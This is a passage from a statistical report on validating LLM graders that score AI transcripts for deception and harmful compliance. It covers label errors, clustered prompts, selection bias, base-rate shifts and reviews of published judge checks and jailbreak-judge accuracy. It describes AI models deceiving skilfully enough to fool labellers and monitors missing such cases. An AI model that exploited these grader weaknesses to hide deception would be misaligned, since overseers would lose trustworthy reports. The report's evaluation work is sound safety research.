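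Adjudication is more useful because it removes errors. If a third person settles the seven disagreements and always gets them right, the only errors left are in the 1% of transcripts that both labellers got wrong. A calibrated 0.9 then shows up as 0.89. If the third person also errs 10% of the time, the remaining error is 2.8% and 0.9 shows up as 0.88. This takes about 87 readings instead of 40. Using those readings to label 87 different transcripts once each would reduce chance variation, but 0.9 would still show up as 0.82.

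All of this requires labellers to make their mistakes independently. If a skilful deception fools every reader, the labellers will agree, and neither adjudication nor the disagreement rate will reveal the error.

Researchers can drop the assumption that errors are equally common in both directions if they have more data. Hanada and Futami show that two labellers are enough if the transcripts fall into a high-rated and a low-rated group with different true rates. In each group, researchers can measure how often each labeller says "deceptive" and how often both do. These six numbers determine the six unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the true rate in each group. With three labellers, the pattern of agreement is enough without the groups.

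In their simulations, the smallest data set had 500 examples with three labels each. They also tested recalibration on four data sets, including income and credit records, with simulated labelling errors. The original models had an average calibration error of 6.4 to 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting each bin to match the raw labels increased the error on three of the four data sets, while adjusting to the corrected labels reduced it to between 0.8 and 2.4 points. In a test on images of animals and vehicles with real human labelling errors, recalibrating to the raw labels improved the model's calibration when measured against those labels but worsened it when measured against the reference labels.

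With forty transcripts, each of the two groups would have only twenty, too few to estimate six unknowns. It is more practical to repeat the calibration test with a few plausible error rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Forty transcripts from ten prompts

Evaluators often generate several transcripts from each prompt. If a model deceives in one transcript, it will probably deceive in the next one from the same prompt, so the second outcome adds less information than one from a new prompt. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar outcomes from the same prompt are, as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between prompts. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical.

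With m transcripts per prompt, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = n / design effect.

Suppose forty transcripts come from ten prompts, four from each, and the correlation within a prompt is ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, so the forty transcripts carry as much information as about 21 independent ones. Two transcripts from each of twenty prompts would carry as much as about 31. Generating more transcripts from the same ten prompts has limited benefit, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.3, or about 33.

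Ignoring the correlation produces extra false alarms. The test from an earlier section rejects calibration if forty transcripts rated at 0.9 include eight or more misses. A calibrated grader fails this test 4.2% of the time if the outcomes are independent. If the forty transcripts come from ten prompts and misses have a correlation of 0.3 within prompts, a calibrated grader fails about 10% of the time (assuming a beta-binomial distribution, the standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes).

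Clustering also makes a sample more likely to miss a behaviour that does occur. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ten prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 also give a design effect of 1.9. Thirty transcripts from three such templates therefore provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. If none shows the behaviour, the upper limit for its true rate is about 21%, compared with 12% for 30 independent transcripts. The paper cautions that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough approximation.

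The correlation that matters for a calibration check is between the gaps y − p, not the outcomes themselves. If the grader gives higher ratings to transcripts from prompts that provoke deception, the gaps may be much less correlated than the outcomes. But if it overrates or underrates every transcript from a prompt, the gaps can be more correlated.

### Planning by the number of sources

Ten prompts are too few to estimate ρ reliably, so the estimate has to come from other data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision an evaluation loses when its problems share sources.

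One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school maths problem by changing details in a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from 15 questions not used in the test. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their coverage for the ten-template sets to 93%. The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage reached only 76%.

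The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The 100-template sample included a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this predicted the factor almost exactly.

Qiu's other main test used SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix problems in 12 software repositories. The correlation within repositories was only about 0.04, but forty tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 random ones. Results from ten earlier systems predicted this loss well for a typical new system, and results from just three predicted it nearly as well.

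The effective sample size depends heavily on the kind of source. Forty transcripts from ten prompts would have an effective size of 36 at the lower of those two correlations and 12 at the higher. Neither value applies directly to deception labels because, as Qiu stresses, ρ is specific to a model and benchmark. A team that has already labelled similar transcripts can estimate ρ from them, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several problems each. Resampling whole sources from the evaluation itself is a common alternative, but its intervals covered the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

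When a team can still choose its transcripts, the easiest solution is to take one from each of forty prompts.

### Choosing by score and choosing by suspicion

Teams rarely label transcripts completely at random, and this is harmless for the calibration curve if the choice depends only on the grader's rating. Suppose a team labels every transcript rated at 0.9 and one in ten of those rated at 0.1. Within each rating, the labelled transcripts are still a random sample, so

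P(Y = 1 | p, labelled) = P(Y = 1 | p).

This fails if people choose transcripts that look suspicious. Suppose a calibrated grader rates 100 transcripts at 0.3, and 30 are deceptive. A reader skims them and picks out 18 of the 30 deceptive ones and 14 of the 70 honest ones for labelling. Of these 32 transcripts, 56% are deceptive, so the grader seems to have badly underestimated the risk. In general, this kind of selection multiplies the odds of the behaviour by

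(chance of choosing a positive) / (chance of choosing a negative),

which here is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If the ratio is the same at every rating, it turns 0.1 into 0.25 and 0.9 into 0.96. The Cox slope stays at 1 and only the intercept changes, so the grader looks as if all its ratings are too low.

Selection can also happen after labelling. If a team discards transcripts on which its labellers disagree, it keeps the clear cases, where the grader is probably more accurate too. Using the labelled transcripts to improve the grader's prompt causes a similar problem, because the final prompt is the one that did best on those particular cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to tune the grader on separate data and to draw the cases for labelling at random, or to disclose that they could not.

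### Weighting twenty labels from each end

Suppose a grader has scored 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them high and 950 low. A random sample of 40 would contain two high-scored transcripts on average, and none 12% of the time. To learn about high scores, a team could label 20 transcripts from each group.

The calibration curve needs no adjustment, but any figure for all 1,000 transcripts does, including the ECE and the Brier score. Each label must count for the number of transcripts it represents:

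weight = transcripts in the group / labels from the group.

The weight is 50 / 20 = 2.5 for a high-scored transcript and 950 / 20 = 47.5 for a low-scored one. If the gap between ratings and outcomes is 0.20 in the high group and 0.02 in the low group, the unweighted average is 0.11, but the correct, weighted average is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029.

Unequal weights reduce precision, and a standard formula gives the effective sample size:

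(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (20 × 2.5² + 20 × 47.5²) = 22.

The 40 labels therefore count as about 22 for estimates over all 1,000 transcripts. The 20 low-scored transcripts carry almost all of the weight, so one wrong label among them would change the estimated frequency of deception by 4.75 percentage points.

The figure of 22 assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups. If 70% of the high-scored transcripts and 5% of the low-scored ones are deceptive, outcomes vary much less in the low group, and the forty labels are worth about 35 random ones. The table shows the standard errors for this case.

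| Labels from high and low groups | Standard error, all transcripts | Standard error, high-scored transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 4.7 points | 10 points |
| 4 and 36 | 3.6 points | 23 points |
| 2 and 38 | 3.7 points | 32 points |

Taking half the labels from the high group lowers overall precision by about one point but makes the estimate for high scores more than twice as precise. This is a good choice if the team wants to know whether it can act on a high score. If the team mainly wants an average over all transcripts, it should label the groups roughly in proportion to their size.

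Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured this loss of precision in a similar setting. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from a simulated sample of 200 labels. Sampling equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for sampling in proportion to group size. The best possible allocation, which also accounts for how much outcomes vary within each group, reduced the error only to 2.4. The stated confidence doesn't need to be calibrated for any of these estimates, because it is used only to sort the answers into groups.

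### Which cases should people label?

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the judge's ratings for every case and human ratings for a sample, with more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group of 500 cases and 30% in another. Human ratings of 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second give the same precision as 200 human ratings without a judge.

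Most of this saving comes from using the judge at all. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, Kim's allocation saved at most 13% of the labels, and just over 2% when the judge was moderately good in both groups. A team with forty labels would gain little from Kim's allocation, and would first need a pilot study to find out where the judge is weak.

In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other language models as stand-ins for human labellers. They draw 20 random subsets of the cases, measure how well the judge agrees with the other models on each, and give people the subset to label where this agreement is closest to its value over all the cases. Across 15 data sets, the method estimated the correlation between judge and human scores with 19% less error than random selection. The method gives up the guarantee of being right on average in return for a smaller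 typical error, which can be sensible with few labels.

But Unell and colleagues estimated correlations, not calibration curves. Their method chooses cases partly by other models' scores, which may contain information about the outcome that the grader's rating lacks. The argument that choosing cases by rating leaves the curve unbiased therefore does not apply. Until someone tests the method on calibration, choosing cases at random within each range of ratings is safer.

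A team can also change how it selects cases for human review as labels come in, as long as the selection stays partly random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that does this by updating each case's chance of review. Its guarantees depend on the random selection of cases, not on the accuracy of the judges. In simulations, they held when the judges were biased, when their errors had a correlation of 0.82, and when all of them failed together on 8% of cases. Poor judges only make the method less efficient. The simulations used about 500 to 1,500 human labels, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs with forty.

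### The next model's transcripts

Even a perfect check applies only to the kind of transcripts it used. The simplest change is in how common the behaviour is. Suppose a grader is calibrated on a set in which half the transcripts are deceptive, and a team then uses it on traffic in which 1% are. If deceptive and honest transcripts otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds at each rating are

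new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A rating of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 × (1/99) = 0.09, so the behaviour now occurs in only about 8% of the transcripts with that rating. A team that knows both base rates can correct for this by shifting the log odds.

A new model is harder to handle because its transcripts may also look different. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a judge's calibration can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the new model may write in a style that the judge scores too high or too low. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a judge that looks for harmful responses was right about 45% of the time on one model's answers to direct requests and 58% on another's.

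Researchers can correct a model's judged accuracy using the rates at which the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring these rates on one model and reusing them for others can produce large errors. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sharing one correction between the models made Gemma look 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points). On maths questions, where the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the models, the shared correction still produced a gap of 9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

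A grader's scores alone don't show how often the new model's transcripts contain the behaviour, so someone has to label some of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests whether the average gap between outcomes and corrected scores is still zero on the new model's responses. For a grader's probabilities, this is the comparison of totals described earlier. With forty new labels and the four ratings in our example, the standard error of the average gap is 0.063, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the gap moves by about 18 percentage points. A team can instead use the old model's results as the starting point for partial pooling, with a prior wide enough to allow for real differences between models.

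## How have graders of AI safety behaviour been checked?

Researchers typically check a grader by comparing its output with human judgements and reporting a correlation or agreement score, as Dubois, Coppock and colleagues note in *Skewed Score* (2025). Five checks from 2025 and 2026 show how this works for safety behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled the forty transcripts they used to check the judge in *Bloom*. Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five ways of building a grader in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report published in April 2026. One of their four data sets came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that receives a separate rubric for every prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared how judges and people evaluated customer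 service calls. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) used a judge to score 90,000 chatbot replies.

| Check | What the grader judged | Human labels | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 12 behaviours, scored 1 to 10 | 40 transcripts, labelled by the researchers | Rank correlation |
| Dev and colleagues (HarmBench part) | Compliance with harmful requests, scored 0 to 3 | 596 responses, three people each | Average absolute error |
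| Li and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | 236 responses | Share of verdicts that agree |
| Singh and colleagues | Ten measures of quality and safety | 242 conversations, three annotators each | Ratio of average scores |
| Reani and colleagues | Harm and four other qualities, scored 1 to 7 | 36 replies as examples, five raters each, and a held-out set | Correlation and average error |

These graders gave verdicts or scores, and none of the five checks compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies. This is easy to miss because researchers use "calibrated" in several ways. Gupta and colleagues use it to mean that the judge and the humans put transcripts in the same broad range of scores. Reani and colleagues call their judge "human-calibrated" because its prompt includes examples with human ratings. Dubois and colleagues use it for a grading scale with sensibly spaced steps. A grader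 could meet all three standards and still be wrong about half of the verdicts it gives a 90% probability of being right.

### How precise are the agreement figures?

Li and colleagues tested a system in which a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, listing the specific harms a response could cause and exemptions such as refusals and general explanations. Their main judge agreed with the human labels on 95.34% of 236 responses when it used these rubrics, and on 87.29% when it used a generic safety prompt. These percentages correspond to 225 and 206 responses, so the exact 95% intervals are 92% to 98% and 82% to 91%.

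The judge graded the same responses with and without the rubrics, so the two versions should be compared only on responses that one got right and the other got wrong. In the least favourable case, the two versions would have no errors in common, and the rubrics would have corrected 30 errors and introduced 11. Even then, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. The rubrics also raised the agreement of two other judges, by 9 and 5 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

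A sample of 236 could also have supported a basic check of the judge's calibration. Suppose the judge had stated 95% confidence in every verdict. A test that rejected calibration at 19 or more errors would have a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a calibrated judge, and an 87% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 90%.

The agreement rate does not show whether the judge missed unsafe responses or wrongly flagged safe ones. Suppose 20% of the responses, or about 47, were unsafe. If all 11 errors were unsafe responses judged safe, the judge missed 23% of the unsafe responses. If all 11 were safe responses judged unsafe, it caught every unsafe response and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones. A judge that called everything safe would still agree with the humans 80% of the time. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.864, but this measures agreement between two AI judges, which may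 make the same mistakes.

Chance affects the results of smaller checks much more. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, the judge agreed with the author in 36 of 54 cases (exact interval 53% to 79%), which was no better than giving the same answer every time. To beat the 67% agreement from a constant answer at the 5% level, a judge would need to agree in at least 43 cases, and a judge with a true agreement rate of 80% would do so only about 61% of the time. A check this small could therefore easily fail to detect a moderately useful judge.

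The forty *Bloom* transcripts have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues tried eleven judge models, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86. Its approximate 95% interval, 0.72 to 0.93, includes the 0.75 of the second-best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best of eleven results on the same forty transcripts is also likely to be partly luck. Gupta and colleagues add that these two models may have an advantage because the team refined the judge's prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

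### An error score can reward overconfidence

Dev and colleagues' check had more labels than any of the other four. Three people had marked each of the 596 HarmBench responses as harmful compliance or not, and adding up their marks gave a score from 0 to 3. Dev and colleagues measured each grader's average absolute distance from this score, divided by the length of the scale.

The simplest method, called a single rubric, puts the instructions, the scoring scale and the response into one prompt. Criteria decomposition uses a language model to break the rubric into smaller weighted criteria. Metaprompting uses a language model to rewrite the rubric in more detail. Prompt optimisation searches automatically for the wording with the smallest error on artificial examples. The fifth method, which checks a list of required items one by one, was not part of the HarmBench comparison.

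| Method | Error with GPT-4.1 | Error with GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.235 | 0.218 |
| Metaprompting | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.469 | 0.116 |

Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for grading, had an error of 0.346 with a single rubric. The single-rubric method had the lowest error for all five models tested. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. Metaprompting produced errors between 0.436 and 0.437 for four of the five models, which might mean that the rewritten rubric led those models to give almost every response the same score.

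An average error of 0.098 is about 0.29 points on the four-point scale. A grader could get this average by being one point off on 29% of the responses and right on the rest, or by being three points off, the largest possible error, on 10% and right on the rest. The second kind of error would be much more dangerous in a safety evaluation.

Absolute error is also a poor guide for choosing a grader that states probabilities. Suppose 70% of the responses of a certain kind are harmful. A grader that states 0.7 for all of them has an average absolute error of

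0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

A grader that gives a score of 1 has an average absolute error of only 0.30, because it is exactly right 70% of the time. Absolute error therefore rewards overconfidence, unlike the Brier score. This may partly explain why the single rubric did better than criteria decomposition, which adds up partial scores and so probably gives more scores in the middle of the scale.

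The HarmBench labels could support a much better test. If a grader assigned a probability to each of the 596 responses, and its ratings were spread like those for our forty transcripts, the 95% interval for its calibration slope would be about 0.3 wide. That is close to the precision medical researchers ask for, and the test would need no new human labels. However, it would only cover compliance with harmful requests, and a grader that is calibrated for that may not be calibrated for deception.

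Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three non-experts on 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 percentage points lower than theirs in a simple regression. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the gap was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The regression's 288 scores provide less information than 288 independent scores would. They all concern the same 48 answers, and GPT-4.1's three sets of scores are probably near-copies because the researchers turned off the model's randomness.

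### When the averages disagree

Singh and colleagues compared the scores that humans and two model judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave to telecom and retail calls handled by AI voice agents. For each measure, they divided the average human score by the judge's average score, so a ratio of 1 means the averages match.

On the telecom calls, the two safety measures were among those that diverged most. Human and model scores differed by a factor of 4.0 to 6.1 for "irreversible action safety" and 3.1 to 5.6 for "safety recall". In one set-up, the human average for irreversible action safety was 0.98, which implies an average of about 0.18 from GPT-4.1. All three annotators gave high scores, so one unusual annotator doesn't explain the gap. Some other measures diverged just as much. For example, the judges' scores for reaching the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors were four to nine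 times the human scores.

On retail calls, by contrast, the safety ratios were between 1.1 and 1.8, and the ratio for the error rate was between 2.9 and 6.0. Checking the judge only on retail calls would have given a team little warning of the gap on telecom calls.

The meaning of the safety gap is unclear. Singh and colleagues interpret it as humans recording more safety events and judging more strictly. But if a higher score means safer behaviour, as the measure's name suggests, the humans were more lenient. Some of the human averages for safety recall also exceed 1, which is impossible if recall has its usual meaning, the share of cases found. Because of these problems, the study is better evidence that judges and people can differ greatly than of which is stricter.

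Matching averages would not have shown that the judge was reliable either. If humans flag ten calls out of forty and a judge flags ten different ones, the ratio of their flag rates is 1 even though they flagged none of the same calls.

Reani and colleagues compared scores reply by reply, which avoids this problem. They studied whether a chatbot told to be sarcastic or cold keeps that style over 100 turns. Five people rated 36 replies, one for each combination of three styles, four subjects and three stages of the conversation. When the judge scored a new reply, its prompt included three of these replies, chosen to match the new one closely in style, subject and stage, with all five people's ratings and reasons.

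On a held-out set, the judge's harm scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating and an average error of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Its scores for how humanlike a reply seemed had a correlation of 0.54 and an average error of 2 points. The human raters also agreed less about this quality, so part of the error may come from the quality being poorly defined.

Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to measure. The sarcastic style initially raised the harm scores by 1.9 to 2.8 points, far more than the judge's typical error. But over 100 turns, the cold chatbots' scores for seeming humanlike rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, on a measure where the judge was typically off by 2. Averaging thousands of replies removes random errors, and a constant error cancels out when researchers compare early and late replies. But if the judge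 scored later replies more generously, that alone could produce a rise of this size. To rule that out, the researchers would need to compare the judge's errors on early and late replies, but the 36 examples include only twelve from each stage.

### A statistical model of the grader's bias

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose a way to separate such errors from random noise. They fit one regression that estimates how scores depend on both the grader and the model being graded. All of their examples use simulated data, so the paper does not provide evidence about real graders.

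In the simplest example, a researcher and a grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The model assumes that each score comes from a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cut-offs divide into ten ranges. The position is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × X,

where X is +1 for the grader and −1 for the human. The probability of a score of j or lower then follows from

log odds of (score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ,

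where cⱼ is the cut-off between scores j and j + 1. The difference between grader and human on the hidden scale is 2β₁, and a negative value means that the grader gives lower scores.

The hidden scale has no natural units, so one has to convert the difference back to scores. Suppose β₀ is 0, the cut-off between 6 and 7 is also 0, and 2β₁ is −1. The human's position is then 0.5 and the grader's is −0.5. If a score of 7 or higher counts as showing the behaviour, the human will report it in 62% of answers and the grader in only 38%.

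The analysis then proceeds in steps:

1. Fit one model with the grader effect β₁ and one without it, and check which predicts left-out scores better.
2. Look at the 95% credible interval for β₁, the range that contains its value with 95% probability given the data and the prior. If it excludes zero, there is clear evidence of a bias.
3. Add a term for the model that wrote each answer. The regression can then estimate which model performs better while accounting for a grader that is strict with both.
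4. Add a separate term for each pair of grader and model. This can reveal a grader that favours answers from its own model family.
5. If there are several graders, treat the humans as one group and the AI graders as another, and use partial pooling within each group to estimate how strict each grader is.
6. Add terms for individual questions to see whether some are harder or cause more disagreement.

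The regression can also explain a poor agreement score. Suppose a human scores three answers 7, 8 and 9, and a grader scores them 5, 6 and 7. They never agree, but only because the grader is two points too strict. Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's estimated bias, simulate new scores and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with more than two graders. In their example, alpha starts below zero and rises substantially after this adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. A simple correction could fix that problem, but not inconsistent judgement.

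According to *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's short guide to the method, the same approach works for yes-or-no verdicts and counts of mistakes.

Like quantile matching, the simplest version of the analysis does not pair scores for the same answer. If a grader gave the right set of scores to the wrong answers, β₁ would be zero, so the analysis would find no bias. Researchers therefore also need an agreement measure such as alpha, which would reveal the problem.

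Forty transcripts would also be too few to show that a bias is negligible. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader as equivalent to a human if the whole credible interval for the grader effect lies between −0.18 and 0.18. If the grader and a human each scored forty transcripts once, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4 even with an estimate of exactly zero. It would take around 200 transcripts to bring the interval within the limits.

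The method compares scores with scores, so it does not test calibration directly. But Cox's test is also a regression of this general type, and researchers could combine the two. They would predict the expert's yes-or-no outcome from the log odds of the grader's stated probability, and let the intercept and slope vary between the models being graded. This would show whether the grader is overconfident about one model's transcripts but not another's, although a few dozen labels would give only a rough answer.

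### How overconfident are LLM judges?

Studies that do test judges' probabilities often find them too extreme, as earlier sections showed, though the size of the error depends on the judge and on how researchers obtain the probability. Much of this evidence comes from other tasks, such as choosing the better of two responses or checking answers to questions, so it gives good reason to suspect that a deception grader is overconfident but doesn't reliably show by how much.

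Guard models provide evidence closer to safety grading. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, the strong classifier whose confident errors *Safety Reconstructed* reported. It agreed with the human labels on 87% of responses when they counted its "controversial" category as unsafe, and on 81% when they counted it as safe. A user could not detect the confident errors from either figure.

Having a judge score the same transcript several times may not reveal overconfidence either. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges, particularly Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Consistent scores make a result easier to reproduce, but they also make the share of runs that agree uninformative as a measure of confidence.

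Extreme overconfidence is one of the few faults that a small sample can reliably detect. Suppose a judge states 99.9% confidence in each of forty verdicts. If it is calibrated, it has a 3.9% chance of making any errors, so a single error is enough to reject calibration at the 5% level. If it is instead right 95% of the time, about as often as the best judge in Li and colleagues' check, it has an 87% chance of making at least one error. But a single wrong label would make even a perfect judge fail this test, so experts should re-examine every transcript on which the judge and the label disagree before anyone draws a conclusion.

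### When agreement is enough

Many teams use graders to decide which transcripts people should read. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an auditing tool that simulates conversations with a model to look for misaligned behaviour. Its launch test used 111 starting instructions on 14 models, or 1,554 combinations. Anthropic says judge models score each conversation and pick out the most concerning ones for human review.

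Reviewers who have time to read fifty transcripts need the fifty most likely to show the behaviour. Taking the square root of every score, or making every probability far too extreme, would leave the same fifty at the top. People then decide for themselves whether each transcript shows the behaviour, so nobody relies on the grader's probabilities. Testing those probabilities would take expert time without changing which transcripts anyone reads.

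This argument is sound, but the team needs to know how many of the top fifty transcripts show the behaviour and how many cases remain among the unread ones. A high correlation over all transcripts is not quite the right evidence for either number. The reviewers will find out the first number anyway. Suppose experts estimate the second by reading twenty random transcripts from the 1,504 below the cut, and they find no deception. The exact 95% upper limit for the rate is 17%, so about 250 deceptive transcripts could still be unread.

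A few dozen labels also give only a rough estimate of how well a grader ranks. The grader in our example has an AUROC of 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.87. Its ranking is probably better than chance, but it could be anywhere from barely useful to quite good.

### When the probabilities need testing

Judge scores need a stronger check when they directly affect a decision. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its judge scores are now part of the evidence about new models as well as a guide for human readers.

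If a team estimates how common a behaviour is by averaging a grader's probabilities, and those probabilities are too high or too low on average, the estimate will be off by the same amount. This can happen even when the grader ranks cases perfectly, because adding 0.1 to every probability raises the estimate by ten percentage points without changing the ranking.

Thresholds on a probability need testing for a different reason. Suppose a team considers a missed deceptive transcript nine times as costly as an unnecessary review. Reviewing a transcript with probability p of deception is worthwhile if

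9 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means p > 0.1. The team should therefore review everything rated above 0.1, but this rule works only if transcripts rated 0.1 are deceptive about 10% of the time. If the grader gave 0.03 to transcripts that were deceptive 31% of the time, the team would skip all of them, missing about 310 deceptive transcripts in every thousand.

A team can choose a threshold without treating the grader's score as a probability. It can label transcripts, count the missed cases and false alarms at several cut-offs, and pick the best one. This is reasonable, and it is the only option for a grader that gives scores from 1 to 10. But the team still has to check the grader at the chosen cut-off, and an overall correlation does not do that. If a judge scored every transcript exactly one point higher than humans did, its rank correlation with their scores would be perfect. But if humans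 gave 10% of transcripts a 6 and 20% a 7 or higher, the judge would give 30% a 7 or higher.

In its main results, *Bloom* counts a behaviour as present if the judge scores it 7 or above. Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that the judge and the humans agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. They argue that agreement at the extremes matters more than matching the whole distribution, because they mostly use thresholds. This argument is convincing if nearly all transcripts score close to 1 or 10. If many score 6 or 7, one-point errors can change the reported rate, and a team with only forty labels would learn more by using most of them on those transcripts.

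## What do a few labels say about the rate of unsafe behaviour?

Most safety evaluations report a rate, such as the share of transcripts that show deception or of harmful requests a model carries out. When a grader judges the cases, its errors change that rate. A team can use a few dozen labels to estimate the errors and correct for them, but the corrected rate is sometimes less precise than a rate estimated from the labels alone.

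### How grading errors change the rate

Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without it that the grader passes. If the true rate is θ, then

share flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. The previous sections used the same formula for human labellers' errors.

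*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 model responses. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful. We can also use these figures to calculate the share that each judge labelled harmful.

| Judge | Harmful responses it flagged | Flags that were correct | Rate it would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
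| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

All four judges date from 2024, so the table shows how large the effect can be, not how well current graders perform.

The share flagged is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)],

and too low when it is above. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for audio models, checked its judge against human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed 3 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then discussed the topic harmlessly. The paper concludes that its published attack success rates are upper bounds. With these error rates, that holds on average as long as the true rate is below about 89%.

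Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the rate by only 4 percentage points. The judge is good enough for estimating the rate on that data, but the balance of errors would change if the behaviour became rarer or more common.

False positives distort results most when an evaluation makes many attempts at each request and counts the attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the grader has a specificity of 95%. If an attack generates 50 responses to each request and the grader's errors are independent, the grader will flag at least one response for 92% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks that sample many responses and keep the one that looks most harmful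 benefit disproportionately from graders' false positives.

### Averaging the stated probabilities

If a grader outputs probabilities, their average is another estimate of the rate. Any average error in the probabilities carries over to this estimate (see the previous section), so they have to be right on average for the population whose rate is being estimated.

Suppose a grader is perfectly calibrated on a set like our forty transcripts and uses the same four ratings equally often. Its average rating is then 0.67 for deceptive transcripts and 0.30 for honest ones. If the team uses it on traffic where 1% of transcripts are deceptive, and both kinds look the same as before, the average rating will be

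0.01 × 0.67 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.30.

The team would report a rate of 30% when the true rate is 1%, even though the grader passed its calibration check.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If we know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the formula for the share flagged to get the true rate:

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

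Suppose a grader flags 80 of 1,000 transcripts, or 8%. Experts have also labelled 20 deceptive transcripts, of which the grader flagged 18, and 20 honest ones, of which it passed 19. The estimated sensitivity is 90% and the estimated specificity is 95%, so the corrected rate is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%.

In other words, about 32 of the 80 flags are correct and 48 are false alarms.

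This estimate is very uncertain. The table shows how far the corrected rate moves if we vary one quantity over its exact 95% interval and hold the other two fixed.

| Quantity | Estimate | Exact 95% interval | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 80 of 1,000 | 6.4% to 9.9% | 1.6% to 5.7% |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 3.2% to 4.7% |
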